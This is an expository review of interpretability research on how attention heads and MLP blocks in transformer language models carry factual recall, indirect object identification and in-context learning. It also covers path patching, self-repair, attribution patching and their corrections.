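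The heads still depend on the MLP blocks. Giving the later attention layers an early version of the subject's stream, from before most of the facts were added, reduced successful extractions by up to half.

Some of the link between subject and answer seems to be in the heads' weights. For each head, Geva and colleagues calculated which tokens its OV circuit would promote if applied to the subject's starting vectors. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten tokens for at least one head. These subject-answer pairs were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and the heads with the most pairs had hundreds each. The calculation is approximate, because in a real run the heads receive the enriched stream. But *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a similar case. Two heads carry a country's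 name to the end of the prompt, and the OV circuit of one of them also partly converts the country into its capital. The other head has no such mapping and mostly amplifies what is already in the stream.

### Partial answers that add up

The extraction test counts an attention layer only if the answer ranks first in its output. The model can still produce the answer when no layer ranks it first, because it adds up the outputs of all its components. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that most contributions in Pythia-2.8B are partial. They used 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations.

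Their method splits a head's direct contribution by the positions it reads. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its contribution to the logit of "Italy" is one too:

u · a_i = Σ_j A_ij (u · W_O W_V x_j)

Here u is the unembedding vector of "Italy", and each term is the part that the head obtained from position j. Summing the terms over the subject's tokens and over the relation's tokens gives two separate scores. For example, one head in layer 23 added 0.96 to "Italy" from "The Colosseum" and 0.30 from "is in the country of".

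If the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, averaged over the prompts for a relation, Chughtai and colleagues called the head a subject head. If the relation's share was more than ten times the subject's, they called it a relation head, and they called the remaining heads mixed. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge, but the heads at the two extremes behave quite differently:

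- Subject heads add facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads raise many possible answers, such as the names of many countries, without favouring the right one. For sports prompts, swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between athletes did not reduce performance on average.

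Mixed heads do both, and the MLP blocks at the last position behave much like relation heads. "Italy" is both a country and closely associated with the Colosseum, so every group raises its score and it ranks first. Words that meet only one condition also score highly. For this prompt, "Albania" ranked second and "Rome" third.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that has to recognize multiples of 6. One part adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The numbers 4 and 9 then each score −0.5, and 12 scores 0.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither part can recognize them alone.

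Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the logit. To test whether each group mattered, Chughtai and colleagues removed only what it added directly to the logits, so that later components could not compensate. For the country prompts, removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, so the typical probability of the correct answer fell from 60% to under 2%. Removing the subject heads lowered it to about 17%. For sports, removing the subject heads made little difference, so the balance between the mechanisms depends on the relation.

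A head can read information from a different position than the one where it originated. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one relation head promoted the correct sport for each athlete while reading only the words of the relation. Earlier heads had apparently copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport". When Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation's tokens from reading the athlete's name, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. The split could be more misleading in long prompts, which have many more positions to store information in.

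*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found additive recall in four open-weight models for facts that change over time, such as who holds an office in a given year. The models use the year in two ways. In one, the year first changes the residual stream at the subject, and heads then read the result. In the other, the last position reads the year directly, and MLP blocks there turn it into a preference for the right answer. Most prompts involve both, and their contributions add up.

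### When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

If recall and copying both work by adding to logits, a false statement in the prompt should lead some heads to raise the logit of the true answer and others to raise the logit of the false one. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this with prompts that make a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for Poland's capital. They scored each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B by how much more it directly contributed to "Warsaw" than to "London". They then multiplied the value vectors of high-scoring heads by various factors.

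The strongest result came from one head in layer 15. Scaling this head by a factor of −0.7 made the model give the city from the prompt in 86.2% of 62,992 cases, up from 26%, and the remembered capital in 4%, down from 43%. Strengthening the head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%. A negative factor makes the head push against the answer it normally supports, which is a stronger intervention than switching the head off. The result for −0.7 therefore shows that one head can steer the model, but not that the model normally depends on it to this extent.

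The head also seems to specialize in geography rather than in memory. Its OV circuit mostly promotes geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same factor to CounterFact prompts, which cover many subjects, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer in-prompt answers, and more invalid ones.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, had more success by removing several heads at once. To score a head, they ran the prompt with the false city replaced by an unknown-word token. They then inserted that head's output from this run into a normal run, holding the other heads at their normal outputs, and measured how much the gap between the two answers changed. Removing the heads that favoured the prompt raised the average share of remembered answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing those that favoured memory raised the share of in-prompt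 answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

Jin and colleagues scored the heads only on capitals and then tested them on other relations. The effect was often weaker there, though they conclude that the heads are universal. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. They did not test how removing the heads affects the model's other abilities.

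A head can also support the remembered answer without recalling anything. In the small GPT-2, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that the two heads most favourable to the true answer mainly read the false word in the prompt and lower its logit. Removing both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. A score based on the gap between "Warsaw" and "London" can't distinguish such a head from one that raises the logit of "Warsaw", so calling every high-scoring head a "memory head" is a mistake.

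Later tests suggest that these roles are less stable than the early results implied. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings but saw much less specialization among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The logit of the false word also dropped markedly when the prompt no longer repeated the false statement verbatim, so some of the original effect probably came from copying a repeated phrase. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites findings by Li and colleagues that heads can switch between favouring memory and favouring the prompt when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects.

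Part of the conflict may be settled before the late heads act. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports that in early layers, attention from the subject to the contradicting text suppresses the MLP blocks that would otherwise promote the remembered fact. Blocking this attention shifted the model strongly back towards its remembered answer. A researcher who scored only the MLP blocks would see that they contributed less, but not that attention was the cause.

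### Scores that join heads and neurons

Researchers can also score the units inside a head, and measure which heads activate a given neuron. Yu and Ananiadou do the first by treating each number in a head's value vector as a neuron. The part of the head's output that comes from position j is

A_ij W_O W_V x_j = Σ_k A_ij (w_k · x_j) o_k

where w_k is a row of W_V and o_k is a column of W_O. Each term is a number times a fixed output direction, just as in an MLP block, except that the attention weight also scales it. Their score, the increase in the answer's log-probability when the term joins the stream, therefore works for both kinds of neuron.

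They applied it to six kinds of answer. The table gives the total scores of all neurons of each type in Llama-7B.

| | Languages | Capitals | Countries | Colours | Numbers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention neurons | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

Attention contributes more to languages and countries, and the MLP blocks contribute more to numbers. Someone who studied only one kind of knowledge could easily draw the wrong general conclusion about which component matters more. Related kinds of knowledge also tend to depend on the same heads. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten heads in Llama-7B that scored highest for one kind of answer, the probability of such answers fell by 48.2%, while the probability of unrelated kinds fell by 8.7%.

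Zeroing 200 attention neurons and 100 MLP neurons, chosen separately for each sentence, reduced the probability of the answer by 99.6%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

These neurons contribute directly to the answer, so Yu and Ananiadou also looked for the "query neurons" that activate them. An MLP neuron's activation depends on x · k, where k is its input direction, and this splits into one term for each earlier component:

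x · k = r_0 · k + Σ a · k + Σ m · k

A large term means the component helps activate the neuron. The same calculation works for attention neurons, with w_k in place of k. It showed that MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers activate attention neurons in deeper layers, which then activate the late MLP neurons that promote the answer. Zeroing 1,000 of the early neurons per sentence lowered the answer's probability by about 95% in both models studied. Few of these neurons promote words related to the answer, so a search for neurons by the words they promote would miss most of them.

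Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used the term for a single head, a · k, to find when heads activate neurons that promote a particular token (*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*). In GPT-2 Large, one head activates a neuron for "as" after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". Two different heads activate a neuron for "number", one in phrases about rankings such as "debuted at number one" and the other in phrases like "passport number", so a list of neurons would contain the same entry for both kinds of phrase.

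To test how common such clear patterns are, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to classify new texts. GPT-4's average score was only 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so most descriptions were of little use. Zeroing a head reduced the token's probability more on texts where the head was active, but the reduction was small, perhaps because other heads or self-repair compensated.

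### What a list of neurons can explain

For a prompt about the capital of France, a researcher can use a list of high-scoring neurons to identify which ones add facts at "France" and which ones promote "Paris" at the end. The list can also predict fairly well which neurons the researcher must zero to make the model fail on that sentence.

A list of neurons can't explain why the model answers "Paris" to one question about France and "euro" to another. If the question comes after the country's name, the neurons at "France" have the same activations in both cases, and the difference comes from what the heads later read and write. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for the relation in what each head contributes from each token, and finds that a relation's specificity predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads. A list made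 from the plain question also wouldn't show what happens when the prompt gives a false capital, since attention can then suppress the neurons or outweigh them.

A list of "the neurons for capitals" also applies to fewer sentences than its name suggests, because mostly different neurons matter for different capitals. Yu and Ananiadou checked which neurons ranked among the top 300 in more than half the sentences about the same kind of knowledge. In Llama-7B, only 14.1% of the neurons that promote answers directly and 5.2% of the query neurons did.

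How much a neuron list leaves out also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP blocks play a key role in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention than in the MLP blocks, so a search limited to MLP neurons would miss the components that matter most in those models.

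## Choosing the right name: a behaviour carried mostly by heads

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". This answer is in the prompt, unlike the capital of France, so the model doesn't need to have stored anything about Mary or John. It has to find the names, detect that one of them appears twice, and copy the other. This mostly requires moving information between positions, which only attention heads can do. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small mainly to 26 heads. They call the task *indirect object identification*, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", and many researchers have since used it to test attribution methods.

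### Splitting a preference between two names

Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the behaviour by the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases.

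The model predicts "Mary" less reliably than this may suggest. The right name had an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because another word sometimes ranks first. Such words don't affect the logit difference, and neither does any component that raises both names equally. The logit difference therefore measures how strongly the model favours one name over the other, separately from whether it predicts a name at all.

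The cheapest way to divide the difference among the heads is *direct logit attribution*, the usual name for calculating direct contributions to a logit. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, give a formula for a single token that includes the final rescaling. For the difference between two tokens it becomes

D_h = a_h · [g ⊙ (u_Mary − u_John)] / σ

Here a_h is the head's output at the last position with its mean subtracted, and u_Mary and u_John are the unembedding vectors. The final normalization divides by σ, the spread of the final residual stream, and multiplies coordinate by coordinate (⊙) by the learned weights g. As before, σ keeps its value from the intact run.

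Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that this method misses indirect effects. It can therefore find the heads that write "Mary" into the residual stream at the end of the prompt, but not the heads that detect the repetition of "John".

### Path patching

To find those earlier heads, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which measures how much one component affects the output through another. It needs a second prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". To test whether head A matters because it influences the query of head B, the researcher would:

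1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving head A its output from the second prompt and holding all other heads at their original outputs. The MLP blocks recompute.
3. Save the query that head B would have had in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the saved query in head B, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

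In step 2 the other heads' outputs can't change in response to the change in head A, so head A can affect head B only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure to measure a head's effect on the final stream. They call this a direct effect, but it includes effects that pass through later MLP blocks, so it can differ from direct logit attribution.

They started from the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found. The table lists the resulting classes of heads in the order information flows through them.

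| Class | Heads | Position | Mainly reads | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals the repetition and its location |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Signals the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
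| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | Copies names if the name movers are missing |

On average, the name movers gave the right name 0.59 of their attention. To test what the heads write separately from where they read, Wang and colleagues applied the OV circuit alone to the stream at various names and checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. For each of the three name movers, it was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers would therefore copy nearly any name they read, so the choice of "Mary" must come from their attention.

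That choice depends on the four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). When Wang and colleagues patched the path from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". To test whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid, they patched in outputs from altered prompts. A signal with the right position but an unrelated name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. A signal with the right name but Mary's position lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The position matters more than twice as much as the name, so someone who looked only for heads that write "John" into the stream would miss most of this signal.

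The induction heads would normally predict "went" after the second "John", but later heads in this circuit unexpectedly use their output as a sign that "John" is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens. The finding shows that a head's behaviour on random repeated tokens, the usual test for induction heads, does not fully describe its role.

### How much of the behaviour do 26 heads explain?

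To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads at the positions listed above and replaced all other head outputs with averages. They took the averages over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template, which kept the grammar intact but removed the information about the repeated name. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56.

They kept every MLP block, so the 87% measures how well these heads work with those blocks in place. In a preliminary test, the model still did well when they removed any single MLP block except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed every block after the first.

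A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while leaving out heads that the model can use. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model and so scored better than the circuit of 26. Wang and colleagues tested for *completeness* by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The smaller circuit failed even for random sets of heads, because the full model had other heads to fall back on. The larger circuit passed for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, so it is still missing components that the model can use.

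Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by excluding a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the general mechanism, although they concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

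A method that doesn't use patching provides more support. Chen and colleagues start with each component's direct contribution and trace it back through the queries, keys and values that produced it. When they traced the name movers' queries in 100 prompts, the S-inhibition heads typically ranked first. The other connections that Wang and colleagues reported also appeared near the top in at least 95% of the traces. But components in the first layer received high scores whether or not the prompt contained the task. Chen and colleagues could only distinguish them from the circuit's heads by comparing with control prompts, where the scores of the circuit's heads dropped and those of the first layer barely changed, so a large contribution can be something that the model adds to every text.

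### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They removed the three name movers they knew about to check whether they had missed any, and the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads had begun to contribute more. Part of the compensation came from the negative name movers, which now lowered the right name's logit less, and one of them raised it.

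In the intact model, the name movers contribute more to the answer than any other heads, but a researcher who relied on that 5% would conclude that they hardly matter. Removing the backup heads one at a time would not reveal their role either, because they do little until the name movers are removed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. This training technique randomly switches off parts of the network, which encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, since their 7-billion-parameter model had been trained without it. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they replaced the output of layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In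 the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of what the logit had lost. Attention supplied more of the compensation when the replaced layer was early, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLP blocks.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. They define

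self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In experiments, models compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

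Some of this has nothing to do with backup heads. The final normalization divides the stream by its spread, and removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the spread smaller. Everything that remains then counts for more. If σ is the spread before the removal and σ′ the spread after it, and no later component reacts, the change is

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × Δdirect

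Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and the spread shrinks so that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, and the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the loss of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Later heads and MLP neurons provide the rest of the compensation. A few neurons often account for much of the MLP blocks' share, but which neurons these are varies from prompt to prompt.

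Compensation by later components is a problem for ablation scores mainly because it is uneven. If later components always restored 70% of what was removed, all scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. In practice the amount varies between heads and prompts, so two heads with equal direct contributions can get very different scores. Rushing and Nanda expect the most important components to stand out anyway, because they matter far more than the rest, but a researcher could wrongly include or exclude borderline ones. They recommend holding the normalization fixed or avoiding replacement with zeros, which disturbs the scale most.

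They also question the label "backup", because on more general text some of these heads move names even when the name movers are intact. Whether a head counts as a backup may therefore depend on the prompts. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) avoids the problem by decomposing attention scores in a single unaltered run, and its traces of this task also contain redundant paths.

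### Attribution patching

Patching takes at least one forward pass per component. This is feasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the same model has 32,491 connections between heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations.

*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation a. Patching replaces a with a′, its value on the second prompt. For a small change,

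M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

where ∇M(a) is the gradient. Subtracting M(a) gives the estimate:

effect ≈ (patched activation − original activation) · gradient

One forward pass on each prompt gives the two activations, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The total is three passes, whether the researcher scores 144 heads or billions of neurons.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recommend using the estimates to choose which components to test first, then actually patching the top ones. A component that wrongly scores high takes only one extra pass to rule out, but one that wrongly scores low never gets tested, so missed components are the more serious errors.

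### Why the gradient can miss a head

The estimate would be exact if M changed in a straight line as the activation moved from a to a′. The softmax that turns attention scores into weights is far from a straight line. If a head can read two positions and their scores are 10 and 0, the weight on the first is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10)) = 0.99995

The slope of w with respect to the first score is w(1 − w) = 0.000045. Suppose patching a key lowers this score by 20, from 10 to −10. The weight then falls from nearly 1 to 0.000045, so the head attends almost entirely to the other position. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 20 × 0.000045 = 0.0009, which is about 1,100 times too small.

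A head that attends almost entirely to one position can therefore look as if its keys and queries don't matter. The same small slope reduces the scores of earlier heads that work by directing its attention. In the name task, these could include the S-inhibition heads, which mainly change the name movers' queries. Integrated gradients address the same kind of problem.

Kramár and colleagues identified a second cause of missed components. A component may add 1.0 to the output directly and subtract 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the subtraction by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is. They found MLP neurons with this kind of cancellation in Pythia-12B, including one whose direct effect was 12 times its total effect.

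### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues repair the first problem by calculating the attention weights exactly. For a patched query, they recompute the softmax and multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight:

effect ≈ Σ_j (A′_j − A_j) ∂M/∂A_j

In the example, the change in the first weight is now −0.9999 instead of −0.0009. The same correction applies to keys, and correcting all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. For a prompt about a city and its country in Pythia-12B, the correction greatly reduced the number of attention components that the estimate missed. It covers only the keys and queries themselves, so the score of an earlier head that changes a query still depends on the ordinary gradient through the softmax.

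To deal with cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This takes about one backward pass per layer. The method recovered the worst of the missed neurons for that prompt, but helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be prompt-specific. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many prompts.

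In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) apply integrated gradients to the path between the two prompts. They blend the prompts' starting vectors in different proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients. Five blends are enough in practice, so the gradient calculation takes about five times as much computation. If the attention score in the example moved evenly from −10 to 10, the five points would be −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10. The average slope there is 0.043, which gives a predicted fall of 0.86, close to the true value of almost 1. Because the averaging happens at the input, it also improves the scores of earlier heads.

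Hanna and colleagues scored connections between components and used the scores to build circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. Averaging gradients gave circuits that were at least as faithful as those from the plain gradient, and more faithful on many tasks. Both kinds shared many components with circuits found by patching, so a large overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee that the new one reproduces the behaviour.

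Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, address a problem that remains even with exact patching. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same value. If one score drops, its weight moves to the other position, and the head's output stays the same. Neither score seems to matter, although lowering both would change the output. The gradient with respect to an attention score shows how this differs from saturation:

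∂M/∂s_j = A_j Σ_k A_k (G_j − G_k)

Here s_j is the score for position j, A_j is its weight, and G_j is the gradient with respect to that weight. In the saturated case, the result is small because the weight A_k on the other position is nearly zero. In the redundant case, both weights are large, but G_j and G_k are equal and cancel.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. It flattens the softmax when calculating the gradient, so that positions with other values also count. It holds the normalization fixed, which removes that source of self-repair. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because otherwise the input gets credit twice. For example, if a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 180. Setting x to zero therefore lowers the product by 180, but the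 gradient estimate of that drop is 360.

Edin and colleagues compared the methods by how much of the behaviour survives in circuits of different sizes. On the name task in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching scored 1.20, averaging along a path 1.85, and GIM 2.24, while a random ranking scored 0.25. Across all tasks and models, the three methods averaged 0.93, 1.56 and 2.13. On a second measure that ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM did about as well as path averaging, so its advantage may come mainly from getting the signs right. Of GIM's three changes, the flattened softmax may contribute the least. In a related test on input words, removing it often made little difference, while removing either of the others usually did much more harm.

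Exact patching of each connection scored 2.30 on the name task in the small GPT-2, slightly better than GIM. In Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, it scored only 1.21, against 2.02 for GIM. Exact patching can score lower than an approximation here because it measures each connection separately, and a good circuit depends on how the connections interact. *Matryoshka Attribution*, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), learns directly which components to keep and outperforms GIM on the same benchmark.

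GIM's scores also measure something different from those of ordinary patching. In the example with two equal positions, changing one score has no effect, so a score of zero is correct for that intervention. GIM estimates what would happen if several scores changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this is the right quantity only if the change under study would affect all of those scores, and they assume that it would.

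## Tasks shown by example: heads that drive the answer and heads that represent the concept

A prompt can show a task through examples instead of stating it, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", where the next word should be "dirty". Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Since "clean →" alone doesn't indicate that the task is to give the opposite, the model has to infer this from the earlier pairs, and only attention heads can move that information to the end of the prompt.

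### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first tested whether the residual stream carries the task. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 as the model processed prompts with a new word and no examples, it gave the right antonym in 24.3% of cases.

To find the heads responsible, they scored each one as follows:

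1. Average the head's output at the last token over many antonym prompts. Call the average ā_h.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the examples no longer show a task. The probability of "dirty" falls.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by ā_h, and measure how much of the probability returns:

effect(h) = P(dirty | shuffled prompt, output of h set to ā_h) − P(dirty | shuffled prompt)

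The mean over many prompts and tasks is the head's *average indirect effect*. The method is activation patching, except that the inserted value is an average over many prompts. That average contains information about the task the prompts share and little about any particular word. Todd and colleagues scored only heads, so their results don't show how much the MLP blocks contribute.

In GPT-J they kept the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448 and added up their average outputs for a task. The sum is the task's *function vector*:

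v = Σ_h ā_h

The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. Todd and colleagues added the vector to the stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-French translation.

| | No examples | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J with the averaged stream | 9.5% | 79.5% |
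| GPT-J with the function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only the words the model gets right when it sees ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. In sentences that prompted GPT-J for a word's meaning, adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

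Function vectors seem to do more than promote likely answers, although the vector for capitals does promote "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether this promotion explains their effect, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched a function vector's top 100 tokens. The substitute for antonyms reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they work mainly by changing what later layers compute.

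### Are these just induction heads?

The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to similar positions and were already a leading explanation of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

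In seven models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no head in common. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads is therefore likely to remove some heads that also carry the task.

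To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt excluded from each group any head in the other group's top 2%. Before this exclusion, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones. Afterward, in models with more than a billion parameters, it did no more harm than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

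The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on answers to this type of prompt, whereas the induction score only measures where a head attends on repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and testing their removal on 19 others.

Their result also seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who had attributed learning from context to induction heads. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measured this learning. Olsson and colleagues looked at how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, they found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models.

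Function-vector heads may still develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, and no head showed the reverse pattern. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads may instead do both jobs, so their attention on the induction test becomes more diffuse. That explanation fits poorly with the harm done by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. Removing induction heads during training would test the stepping-stone idea more directly.

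### Ranking heads by what they represent

Since a function vector can make a model produce antonyms, it is tempting to say that it represents the concept of an antonym. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this by changing the format of the prompt while keeping the concept the same. They used seven concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each appeared in three formats:

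- open-ended examples in English, like the one above
- open-ended examples in another language, French or Spanish
- multiple-choice questions in English, which the model answers with a letter

The researchers ran 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination, on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

They ranked every head twice. The first ranking used the average indirect effect across all formats. The second used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, which is 1 if the outputs point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then labelled each pair 1 if both prompts showed the same concept and 0 if not, regardless of format. The head's score is the rank correlation between the similarities and the labels.

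A small invented example with two concepts and two formats shows how this separates heads:

| Pair of prompts | Label | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
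| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Plural open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Head A gives similar outputs whenever the concept is the same, and scores 1. Head B groups the prompts by format and scores −0.5. A high score, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information.

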